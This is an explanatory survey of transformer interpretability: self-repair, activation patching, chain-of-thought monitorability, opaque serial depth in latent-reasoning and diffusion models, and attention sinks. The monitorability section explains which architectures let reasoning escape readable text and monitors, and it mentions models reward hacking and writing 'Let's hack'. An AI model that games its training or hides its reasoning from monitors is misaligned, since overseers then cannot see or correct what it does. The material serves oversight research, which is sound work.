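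Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output with its output from an unrelated text and compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct contribution.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens, the researchers found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, and they also found it in other models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases, removing a head improved the prediction.

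Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which divides the state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the removal makes the divisor about 2% smaller, the remaining 14.5 grows to about 14.8, so the logit falls by only 0.2. This rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair, and it can happen even when no attention head or MLP changes its behaviour.

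*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show that removing a component can have no effect for two reasons. A later component may be inactive in a normal run and take over only when the first is missing, or it may always cancel the first component's output, so that output never mattered. The result is unchanged in both cases, so telling them apart also requires looking at what the later component does in a normal run.

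Cancellation is common in normal runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, mainly in the first two thirds of the network. Finding information in one layer therefore doesn't show that it will survive into the next. GPT-2 didn't have this pattern, so the classic GPT-2 studies of facts and indirect objects may understate the problem in newer models.

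Tracing can still detect an important head despite self-repair, because backup components replace only about 70% of the lost effect, according to an estimate cited by Heimersheim and Nanda. The more serious problem is that the traced circuit may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model. The two behaved similarly for most sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original lead. The circuit therefore explains how the intact model usually does the task, but doesn't always predict how the model behaves when heads are removed.

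### Unnatural inputs and states

An intervention can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of real prompts. Instead of adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower", for example, they replaced it with "The Colosseum". The effect of the MLPs peaked two to five times higher with noise than with real names, where the peak was barely noticeable.

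They don't conclude that the results with noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, real replacements gave a clearer peak than noise did. In the indirect-object task, noise made a head that Wang and colleagues had found helpful appear harmful. The head normally detects the repeated name, but it largely stopped doing so when there was noise in the embeddings.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar difference using the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. GPT-2 small normally continues with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they gave one head a noisy version of N, but fell only to 88.0% when they gave it a different number. The head apparently helps the model recognise that N is a number, whatever its value. Noise removes both the value and the information that N is a number, while substituting another number changes only the value.

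Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend patching with real text, which keeps the model closer to its normal behaviour. Attention knockout has no equally natural version, because a trained model does not normally lose access to selected earlier tokens. Its results are more convincing when patching with real text gives the same answer.

### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the model's answer. Meng and colleagues tested this by editing one MLP layer in the middle of GPT-2 XL so that, for example, the model would associate the Space Needle with Paris. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But simple fine-tuning, which adjusted one layer without using the tracing results to decide what to write, reached 99.6%. It did worse on rephrased questions, giving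 the new answer 47.2% of the time.

Hase and colleagues raised a stronger objection in 2023. They showed, as Geva and colleagues report, that editing weights can change a fact even when those weights are not where tracing methods locate it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights.

The residual stream may explain why tracing and editing can point to different layers. The last position reads the subject's column in the upper layers, and by then the column contains the sum of everything the lower layers have added. An edit in any of those lower layers can add a new answer to that sum, even if the original fact came from another layer. Tracing can identify states that matter for the original answer, but finding which weights to edit to change that answer requires separate tests.

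## Long computations and the text they must pass through

Patching and knockout experiments usually examine one forward pass. A model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers runs hundreds or thousands of passes, and each pass adds a token that later passes can use. If the model has to write down its intermediate results, people can follow part of a long computation by reading the text, without looking inside the network. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the transformer's design makes writing down intermediate results necessary on hard enough tasks.

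### Why a long computation needs tokens

Their argument has five steps:

1. Within a forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers and rightward through the text.
2. A result from a late layer can therefore return to the first layer only through a generated token.
3. The number of layers is fixed, so a chain of dependent steps that uses no generated tokens can't exceed a fixed length.
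4. Some tasks need a longer chain than that.
5. On those tasks, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the tokens it generates.

In a standard decoder-only transformer, steps 1 to 3 follow from the dependence set, since a state can use only states in lower layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so one pass allows a chain of at most 96 layers, regardless of prompt length. A generated token extends the chain because the top state of one column determines the token, and the token's embedding then passes through all 96 layers in a new column. If the model writes 100 tokens before its answer, the longest chain leading to the answer has 101 × 96 = 9,696 layers.

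A token carries little information. One chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, while the model's hidden state at that position holds thousands of numbers.

The causal mask contributes little to this argument, because the limit comes from the order of the layers. The unmasked encoder that Ewer and colleagues reran on every prefix also has a fixed number of layers and needs a new token to carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

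Korbak and colleagues add that humans can understand the chain of thought by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do. Whether this holds depends on training, so it needs checking for each model.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Step 4 is harder to establish, because a task with many steps may not need a long chain of dependent ones. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes a chain of 1,023 additions. But adding them in pairs, then adding the 512 sums in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds if all the additions in a round happen at the same time. Showing that a task needs a long chain therefore requires showing that no method of solving it has a short one.

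Complexity theorists study this question with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises the results for transformers with a fixed number of layers. A circuit can reproduce such a transformer's computation with a depth that stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, depending on technical assumptions.

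Some problems probably have no circuits this shallow, even though an ordinary computer can solve them in a reasonable time. One example is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. A transformer that writes a chain of thought doesn't have this limit, because each token adds another pass through the model. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Li and colleagues that a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful.

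The planning example depends on conjectures that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. These results also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the number of layers stays the same, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular 96-layer model can solve a particular 500-token problem in one pass. A model may also have memorised the answer, or the problem may be an easy case of a hard type.

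*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) applies the same bound to methods that try to avoid written reasoning. One method trains a model on written reasoning until it can answer directly, but the model still answers in one pass. Another adds filler tokens with content fixed in advance. These add columns to the grid, and so more parallel computation, but they don't carry results from later layers back to the first layer. The paper concludes that no training method can compress the reasoning for a truly serial task into a few tokens.

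The bound also applies to a model that grades someone else's chain of thought in one pass. The grader can check a step if a short computation is enough to derive it from the input and a few earlier steps. If getting from one written step to the next requires a long serial computation, the grader would have to redo that computation. A chain may therefore be too brief for a one-pass grader to check, even if it contains every result that the model writing it passed through text.

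### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much serial computation a model can do between readable steps. Different designs put different amounts of work into a layer, and it isn't obvious whether a normalisation step should count as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth:

depth of a function = the smallest, over all circuits that compute it, of the longest path through the circuit.

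They then treat the whole process of generating text as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as tokens. Each readable point is a function of earlier readable points, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions. If every token counts as readable, this depth equals that of one forward pass at the longest context, however much text the model writes.

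The definition allows gates that combine two numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the maximum or a similar operation, and gates that apply a function to a single number. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n levels, rounded up. The circuit must also be of reasonable size, because a giant circuit could compute anything at little depth by storing the answer to every possible input.

A small MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output takes 9 levels to compute. The first hidden layer takes 2 levels, one to multiply the input by weights and one to replace negative results with zero. The second takes 4, one to multiply, two to add four numbers and one to replace negatives. The output takes 3, one to multiply and two to add four numbers.

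The same method gives 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four Google models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, the largest. The text's length matters little. For the 1B model the formula is

4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the second term is only 8 × 15 = 120.

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually infeasible, so each figure is the depth of one circuit that works. Most of the levels come from the long sums in matrix multiplications, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning.

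### Two counts for the same model

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a simple approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the residual stream vector and S the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The formula assumes attention to the whole text, heads of about 128 numbers and an MLP four times as wide as the residual stream. A model with 32 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072 has a depth of about

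32 × (4 × 12 + 17 + 17) = 32 × 82 = 2,624.

Doubling the text's length adds 32 to this figure, doubling the width adds 128, and doubling the number of layers doubles the figure to 5,248.

This model's depth can't be compared directly with the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues report for Gemma 3 1B, because the two papers allow different gates. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. They therefore count one level for a neuron that multiplies two inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues count three. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half the earlier figure.

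The two papers also differ on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the choice to the user and suggest ways to justify it, while Sheffield and colleagues set a rule that one can apply before training. An output counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added outputs with no human-understandable meaning, and nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if later training turns it into gibberish. A low depth therefore shows that long computations must go through tokens, but not that people can understand those tokens.

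In publicly available models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If this and other past trends continue, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years. They acknowledge a flaw in their definition of depth. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high depth because each of the model's 61 layers runs two normalisation procedures of about 100 levels each, which add 12,200 levels in total. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can hardly contribute to reasoning.

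### What models do without writing

A depth of several thousand allows a good deal of computation. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), models without a separate reasoning phase correctly answered 68% to 95% of questions from MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice collections, with at most 32 tokens of output. But 32 tokens can involve 32 passes, as the paper acknowledges, so these scores don't show what one pass can do. Many of the questions also test knowledge more than reasoning.

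*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) measures planning within a single forward pass, using tasks that have a controlled number of steps and can't be solved by shortcuts. The models found deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but they did much worse than the small transformers in a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues. Those transformers, trained on a curriculum of suitable examples, planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. The practical limit therefore came from what the models had learned in ordinary training, and better training could raise it without changing the architecture.

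*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without a chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) cites this work as evidence that recent frontier models can handle longer tasks without one. If so, fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models improve, even if the architecture stays the same.

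Such tests are hard to interpret. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer at once may fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks could settle which, but it could also teach the model something new.

### Whether the text reports the reasoning

A chain of thought can be necessary for an answer without being a faithful explanation of it. If a long multiplication exceeds what the model can do in one pass, the model has to write down some partial results. It doesn't have to write down which hint in the prompt made it choose a particular method, because it can make that choice within a single pass.

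Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought, like the activations of one layer, shows only part of the process behind a prediction. Tokens might also have meanings for the model that people can't decode. Some harmful actions may need so little reasoning that nothing about them has to appear in the text.

They therefore distinguish two reasons why a model might write out its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may just tend to write its reasoning down because of how it was trained. The argument from serial computation applies only to the first case. When a model explains an easy answer, we can't infer from the architecture that the explanation helped produce it.

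In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that researchers sometimes overstate the case against faithfulness because they test tasks that don't require a chain of thought. This is a fair objection to studies that generalise from easy questions to hard ones. But even when a model needs its chain of thought to solve a hard task, the text may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

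*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further and argues that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states, so researchers should study those by default. It contrasts this view with two others, that the written chain is itself the reasoning and that the text helps mostly by giving the model more serial computation. It argues that extra computation alone doesn't explain why specific internal states can predict or change how a model reasons. The paper's position is compatible with the argument of Korbak and colleagues, which requires only that some intermediate results go through the text. A model could do most of its reasoning internally and still need tokens to connect one part to the next.

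Researchers can test whether the text matters by altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the text probably had little influence. If it does change, the answer depends on those tokens, but the model may still be using them differently from how a human reader would.

Paraphrasing tests this directly. If a model performs as well after someone rewords its reasoning, it must be relying mainly on what the text means. Sheffield and colleagues cite one study in which rewording moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed words that expressed uncertainty. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on either Claude Mythos Preview's original reasoning or paraphrases of it, and the base model performed similarly either way. This second result is indirect evidence, because it shows how useful the texts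 were for training, not how Mythos itself used them.

Training can also change how much a chain of thought reveals. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the text may become less faithful even though the architecture stays the same. Rewarding only correct final answers avoids this direct pressure but does less to keep the text legible.

Monitoring has nevertheless worked in practice. Korbak and colleagues report that models that exploited flaws in their training tasks often wrote about it openly in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". They add that it is unclear how often the models wrote such things because they needed to rather than because they tended to.

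### Designs with another route to the first layer

The argument fails if a result can return to lower layers without becoming a readable token, which continuous latent reasoning is designed to allow. In COCONUT, which Meta researchers proposed in 2024, the model feeds its last-layer state back in as the next input embedding instead of choosing a token. With 1,000 such steps, the opaque serial depth would be 1,000 times that of one pass, or about 2.6 million instead of 2,624 in the 32-layer example above.

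Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that researchers might still be able to decode these states into words, which would lower the depth. The states don't reduce the number of serial steps a task needs. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, a serial task can't be compressed into a few latent steps any more than into a few tokens.

Two related designs keep more of the usual process. One feeds back a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The other adds new tokens with no meaning in human language and trains the model to reason with them. In the second design, results still return to the first layer through tokens, but the premise that people can read those tokens no longer holds.

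A full-bandwidth transformer, which another group proposed in 2026, generates ordinary text and also passes a continuous state from late layers back to early ones. Sheffield and colleagues say it can repeat this throughout the context, so its opaque depth grows with the length of the text. As with COCONUT, a long computation no longer has to pass through the text. This is easier to overlook here because the model still writes a readable chain of thought, which may still be useful.

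Some models use recurrent layers in place of attention, so the number of layers no longer limits the chain. With attention, information moves up a layer whenever it moves to a later position, but in a recurrent layer each position uses the same layer's result at the previous position, so a chain can move right without moving up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the depth then grows with L + T, the number of layers plus the number of tokens, instead of L times the logarithm of T. In Mamba, a recurrent design, the steps are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the 1,024 additions. Its depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's, even if a program runs the steps one after another.

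A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Information can return to the bottom of the block without passing through text, but only as often as the block repeats. If the whole network runs k times, the opaque depth is k times as large. A 60-layer model that runs twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, so looping alone doesn't show that a model has an unusual capacity for opaque reasoning. Looping does challenge the premise that depth is fixed and fairly small, because a developer can add loops without adding parameters.

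Raschka points out that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. The repeated layers add hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. A model with more loops may need fewer reasoning tokens, as may a larger model without loops.

Looping adds much more depth if the loops share cached keys and values. Normally, the first loop at a position can read only first-loop results from earlier positions. Suppose instead that a block runs four times per token and that all four loops read the same cache, which holds only the latest results. The first loop at each position can then read the fourth loop's result from the previous position. Over 1,000 generated tokens, the longest chain has 4,000 runs of the block instead of four. This breaks the premise that information moves only upward within the network, and the model can continue the chain regardless of which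 tokens it generates. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that depth in this design grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### DiffusionGemma

Text diffusion models also break the left-to-right order. Engels and colleagues studied Google's DiffusionGemma, which is adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model that generates one token at a time. DiffusionGemma starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them repeatedly. Positions in the canvas attend to one another in both directions, so a later word can influence an earlier one. When the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the prompt and starts another. Between canvases, information still moves only from earlier to later text.

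After each revision, the model passes on the current tokens and, for each position, the average of the embeddings of possible tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This average vector carries more information than a single token can, so a result computed in a late layer can return to the first layer without being turned into text.

How deep the model is depends on whether one counts these intermediate states as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for a context of about 256,000 tokens:

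| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states not readable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes 48 revisions. In practice, the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce it to about a third.

To find out whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% in each vector. Performance on programming, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. In responses to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word that ended up within ten positions of where they appeared, even in the first revisions. Most of the information required for that performance was thus a guess about the final text.

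This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, but up to 15% of the tokens in early revisions had no such explanation. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the model as deep because pretraining did not give its vectors a clear human meaning. They also doubt that methods for interpreting internal states will keep up as models grow. Engels and colleagues limit their claim to this model and warn that other designs, or much more training on outcomes, could make such states harder to read.

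In tests, a monitor inferred DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its written output about as well as it inferred Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma's responses often filled many canvases, so part of the reasoning still had to pass through finished text. Its chains of thought were shorter than Gemma 4's, which would tend to make them less informative.

### Reasoning out of order

In case studies, Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma working in ways that a left-to-right model can't. Asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after one revision, before the words were fixed, that the text would end by about position 55. The final answer had 50 tokens.

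They also asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to give the answer before its reasoning. After four revisions, its best guess was 9. Over the next three, it worked out the reasoning later in the canvas and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 itself doesn't count. A left-to-right model that starts with "9" can correct the answer later in its output, but can't change the original token. When DiffusionGemma writes code, it often settles the main logic before the variables that appear earlier in the program.

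The model can also represent several possibilities at once. When it wrote a function to check brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions before choosing one. In the question about squares, an early state combined a version with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, so every word after the answer was one position later in the second version. Engels and colleagues saw this only as a way of handling spacing, not of comparing arguments with different meanings.

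In one task, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The final text therefore left out a digit that the later numbers depended on. The computation still passed through text, since a reader could find the 3 in the intermediate tokens, which users don't normally see.

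### What we know about GPT-6 Astra

Looped designs became a more pressing concern in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, describes a report by The Information that OpenAI uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn writes that such models produce readable text only as their final answer. That description fits a model that reasons entirely in latent states, but a looped transformer can still write a chain of thought, as Raschka explains.

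*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

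If Pachocki's figure covers everything between one readable token and the next, Astra is far shallower than COCONUT or full-bandwidth transformers could be. But OpenAI's earlier models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They also cite OpenAI's system card, which reports that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Greater depth or changes in training could have contributed to this, but the public evidence doesn't show which did.

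In his statement, Pachocki doesn't say how many loops Astra runs, if any, or whether they share cached keys and values. He also doesn't say whether the figure covers one token or a whole response, which matters because a model with a shared cache could have a modest depth per token and a very large one over a long response. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Pachocki has said OpenAI will publish more details of the architecture.

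## What an attention weight measures

Attention weights, like a chain of thought, are a part of a model's computation that people can read directly. The model computes them in every forward pass, and a program can draw them as thicker or thinner lines between the words of a text. If a head at "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.9, it multiplies the value vector from "keys" by 0.9 when computing its output at "cabinet". The weight alone doesn't show that the prediction relied on "keys".

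A head computes its output at position i as a weighted sum:

output(i) = a(i, 1) f(1) + a(i, 2) f(2) + … + a(i, i) f(i).

Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, and f(j) is the vector that the head's OV circuit produces from the state at j, calculated by multiplying the value at j by the output matrix. Each weight is the share of one position's value in one head's output, at one layer, for one text. For a text of 100 tokens, the causal mask allows 5,050 weights per head. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, so it computes about 81 million of these weights.

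People mistake this share for four other things:

- the size of the token's contribution, which also depends on the length of f(j);
- the token's effect on the model's output, which also depends on what later layers do with the contribution;
- the importance of the original word, although the state at j may also contain information from earlier words;
- the reason why the head attends there, although a weight of 0.9 could come from a match in grammar, topic or position, or just from low scores everywhere else.

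### Large weights on short vectors

Suppose that a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose vector f has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, with a ninth of the weight.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) made this point and proposed measuring the length, or norm, of a(i, j) f(j) instead of the weight alone. The paper compared the two measures in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the length of f(j) typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

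Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the marker that separates two passages, and that changing this weight hardly affected the model's predictions. The change had little effect because the marker's vectors were short, and tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare words, although the weights of the two groups differed much less.

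Translation can be used to check the method, because people can mark which source word each translated word comes from. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test for a German–English model. Matching each word to the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 48.6%, and using norms reduced it modestly, to 41.4%.

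A norm doesn't include a vector's direction, which also affects the head's output. In the example above, the output has length 0.59 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.41 if they point in opposite directions. Different sets of weights can also produce the same output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that the output doesn't determine the weights when the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. With 100 tokens and value vectors of 64 entries, keeping the output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes 65 conditions on the 100 weights. This leaves at least 35 independent ways to shift weight between tokens, though the head's queries and keys may not be able to produce all of them.

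### Attention sinks

In decoder-only models, the token that draws large weights but contributes little is usually the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found this while trying to run models on texts of unlimited length. When they cached only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens to save memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the original tokens' meaning hardly mattered.

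Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax and the causal mask. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so the head needs a harmless place to put that weight. The causal mask lets every later position attend to the first token, so that token is the easiest one for training to turn into a sink.

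A sink adds little to the attention output if its value vector is small. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. A short key would normally give a low score, but the queries point in nearly the same direction as this key, so the score is still high.

Removing a token with a small value can ruin a model's predictions, even if the head copies almost nothing from it, because the token's weight reduces the weight on other tokens. In the example above, removing the token with a weight of 0.9 from the softmax gives the other token the full weight of 1, which raises its contribution from 0.5 to 5. Setting the first token's value to zero would remove only its own contribution of 0.09.

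Attention knockout also removes tokens from the softmax. Researchers who want to know whether a model was reading information at the first token should therefore also test setting only that token's value vector to zero.

### What models gain from sinks

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that attention sinks protect a model from too much mixing between positions, which can make their states nearly identical. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to a position's state, so the residual connection passes the state on nearly unchanged.

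One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start token, a special token placed before the text. In this head the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head writes a substantial update when it attends to an apostrophe and very little when it attends to the start token.

To test how the start token affects mixing between positions, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through Gemma 7B. The change altered the states at other positions much more when they had removed the start token.

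Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the start token an average weight of at least 0.8 is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and found that sinks were almost absent with 128-token texts and much more common with longer ones. Both results fit the prediction, but they could also arise because large models have more heads and long texts have more irrelevant tokens, so more heads may have nothing useful to read at any one position.

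Which token becomes the sink depends on training. When every training text began with the start token, removing it later eliminated the sinks and raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token used whatever token came first as the sink, and its loss was 2.70.

### Models that need fewer sinks

If heads use sinks in order to do nothing, giving them another way to do nothing should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by adding a gate to each head. From the state at the current position, the gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the head's output by them. They trained several versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters and measured the average weight on the first token:

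| Type of gate | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Separate number for each entry of each head's output | 4.8% |
| One number per head | 7.3% |
| All heads share the same numbers | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values instead of the output | 29.7% |
| Same numbers for every input | 36.4% |
| Gate can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

Sinks nearly vanished only when each head could switch itself off depending on the current position. They stayed almost as strong when the gate could reduce the output by at most half. This is good evidence for the softmax explanation, although *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) still describes the exact mechanism as unclear.

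The best gate also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76, but the gate that couldn't go below 0.5 lowered it to 5.90 with the sinks still in place. About half of the gain therefore came from something other than removing the sinks, and Qiu and colleagues suggest it was the gate's nonlinearity.

They also compared gated and ungated models on RULER, a benchmark for long texts. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the two scored about the same at that length (79.8 and 79.5). When they extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated one scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that nobody has shown the same benefit at the greater lengths newer models handle.

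Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long texts. The gated models are evidence against this, since they performed at least as well without sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) also reports that suppressing sinks did not make language modelling worse. A model may still need some way to limit mixing, and a gate can provide one.

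OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a simpler method, which *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) describes as a learnable sink score for each head. If b is this score, the weights become

a(i, j) = exp(score from i to j) / (exp(b) + sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens).

The weights on actual tokens can then add up to less than 1, and the rest goes to no token at all.

These changes also affect how to read a weight. In a model with one gate per head, position j contributes gate × weight × f(j). If the gate is 0.05, a position with a weight of 0.9 again contributes very little, even though its token is not a sink.

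A large weight on a sink can also mean that the head is passing on information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images without a causal mask. In the first kind, the sink's value vector is near zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In the second, the value vector has ordinary length, so the head adds nearly the same vector to many positions.

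The two kinds of sink look alike in an attention pattern but behave differently in experiments. For the first kind, setting the sink's value to zero made little difference, but removing the attention to it disrupted later states. For the second kind, removing its contribution also mattered. Gating eliminated sinks of the first kind but increased those of the second. We can't tell from image models how common each kind is in language models, so a researcher who finds a sink should check its value before concluding that the head is inactive.

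### Mixing across layers

Norms correct the weights of a single head, but they don't show where the information in a value came from. In "So long and thanks for", the state at position 5 can contain information from all five words after one attention layer. A head in layer 20 that gives position 5 a weight of 0.9 takes its input from a state that has been through 19 layers of mixing, and the word "for" is only one source of that state.

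In the two-step questions of Biran and colleagues, for example, a head at the last position that attends to "Imagine" may copy information about John Lennon, whom the text doesn't mention.

Mixing does not completely erase the original token. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that a learned transformation could usually recover the token from the state at its position, though less reliably in later layers. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that in models such as BERT, well under half of a state after attention came from other positions, partly because the residual connection carries the old state forward.

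### Attention rollout and attention flow

To trace weights back to the original words, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods. Attention rollout treats each state as a mixture of the states below it and works as follows:

1. In each layer, average the attention patterns of all heads into one table W.
2. Account for the residual connection by replacing W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the table with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each position then keeps half of its old state.
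3. Multiply the tables of all layers, A_L × … × A₂ × A₁. Row i of the result gives the share of each original token in the final state at position i.

The multiplication adds up all routes between two positions, and each route counts as the product of the weights along it.

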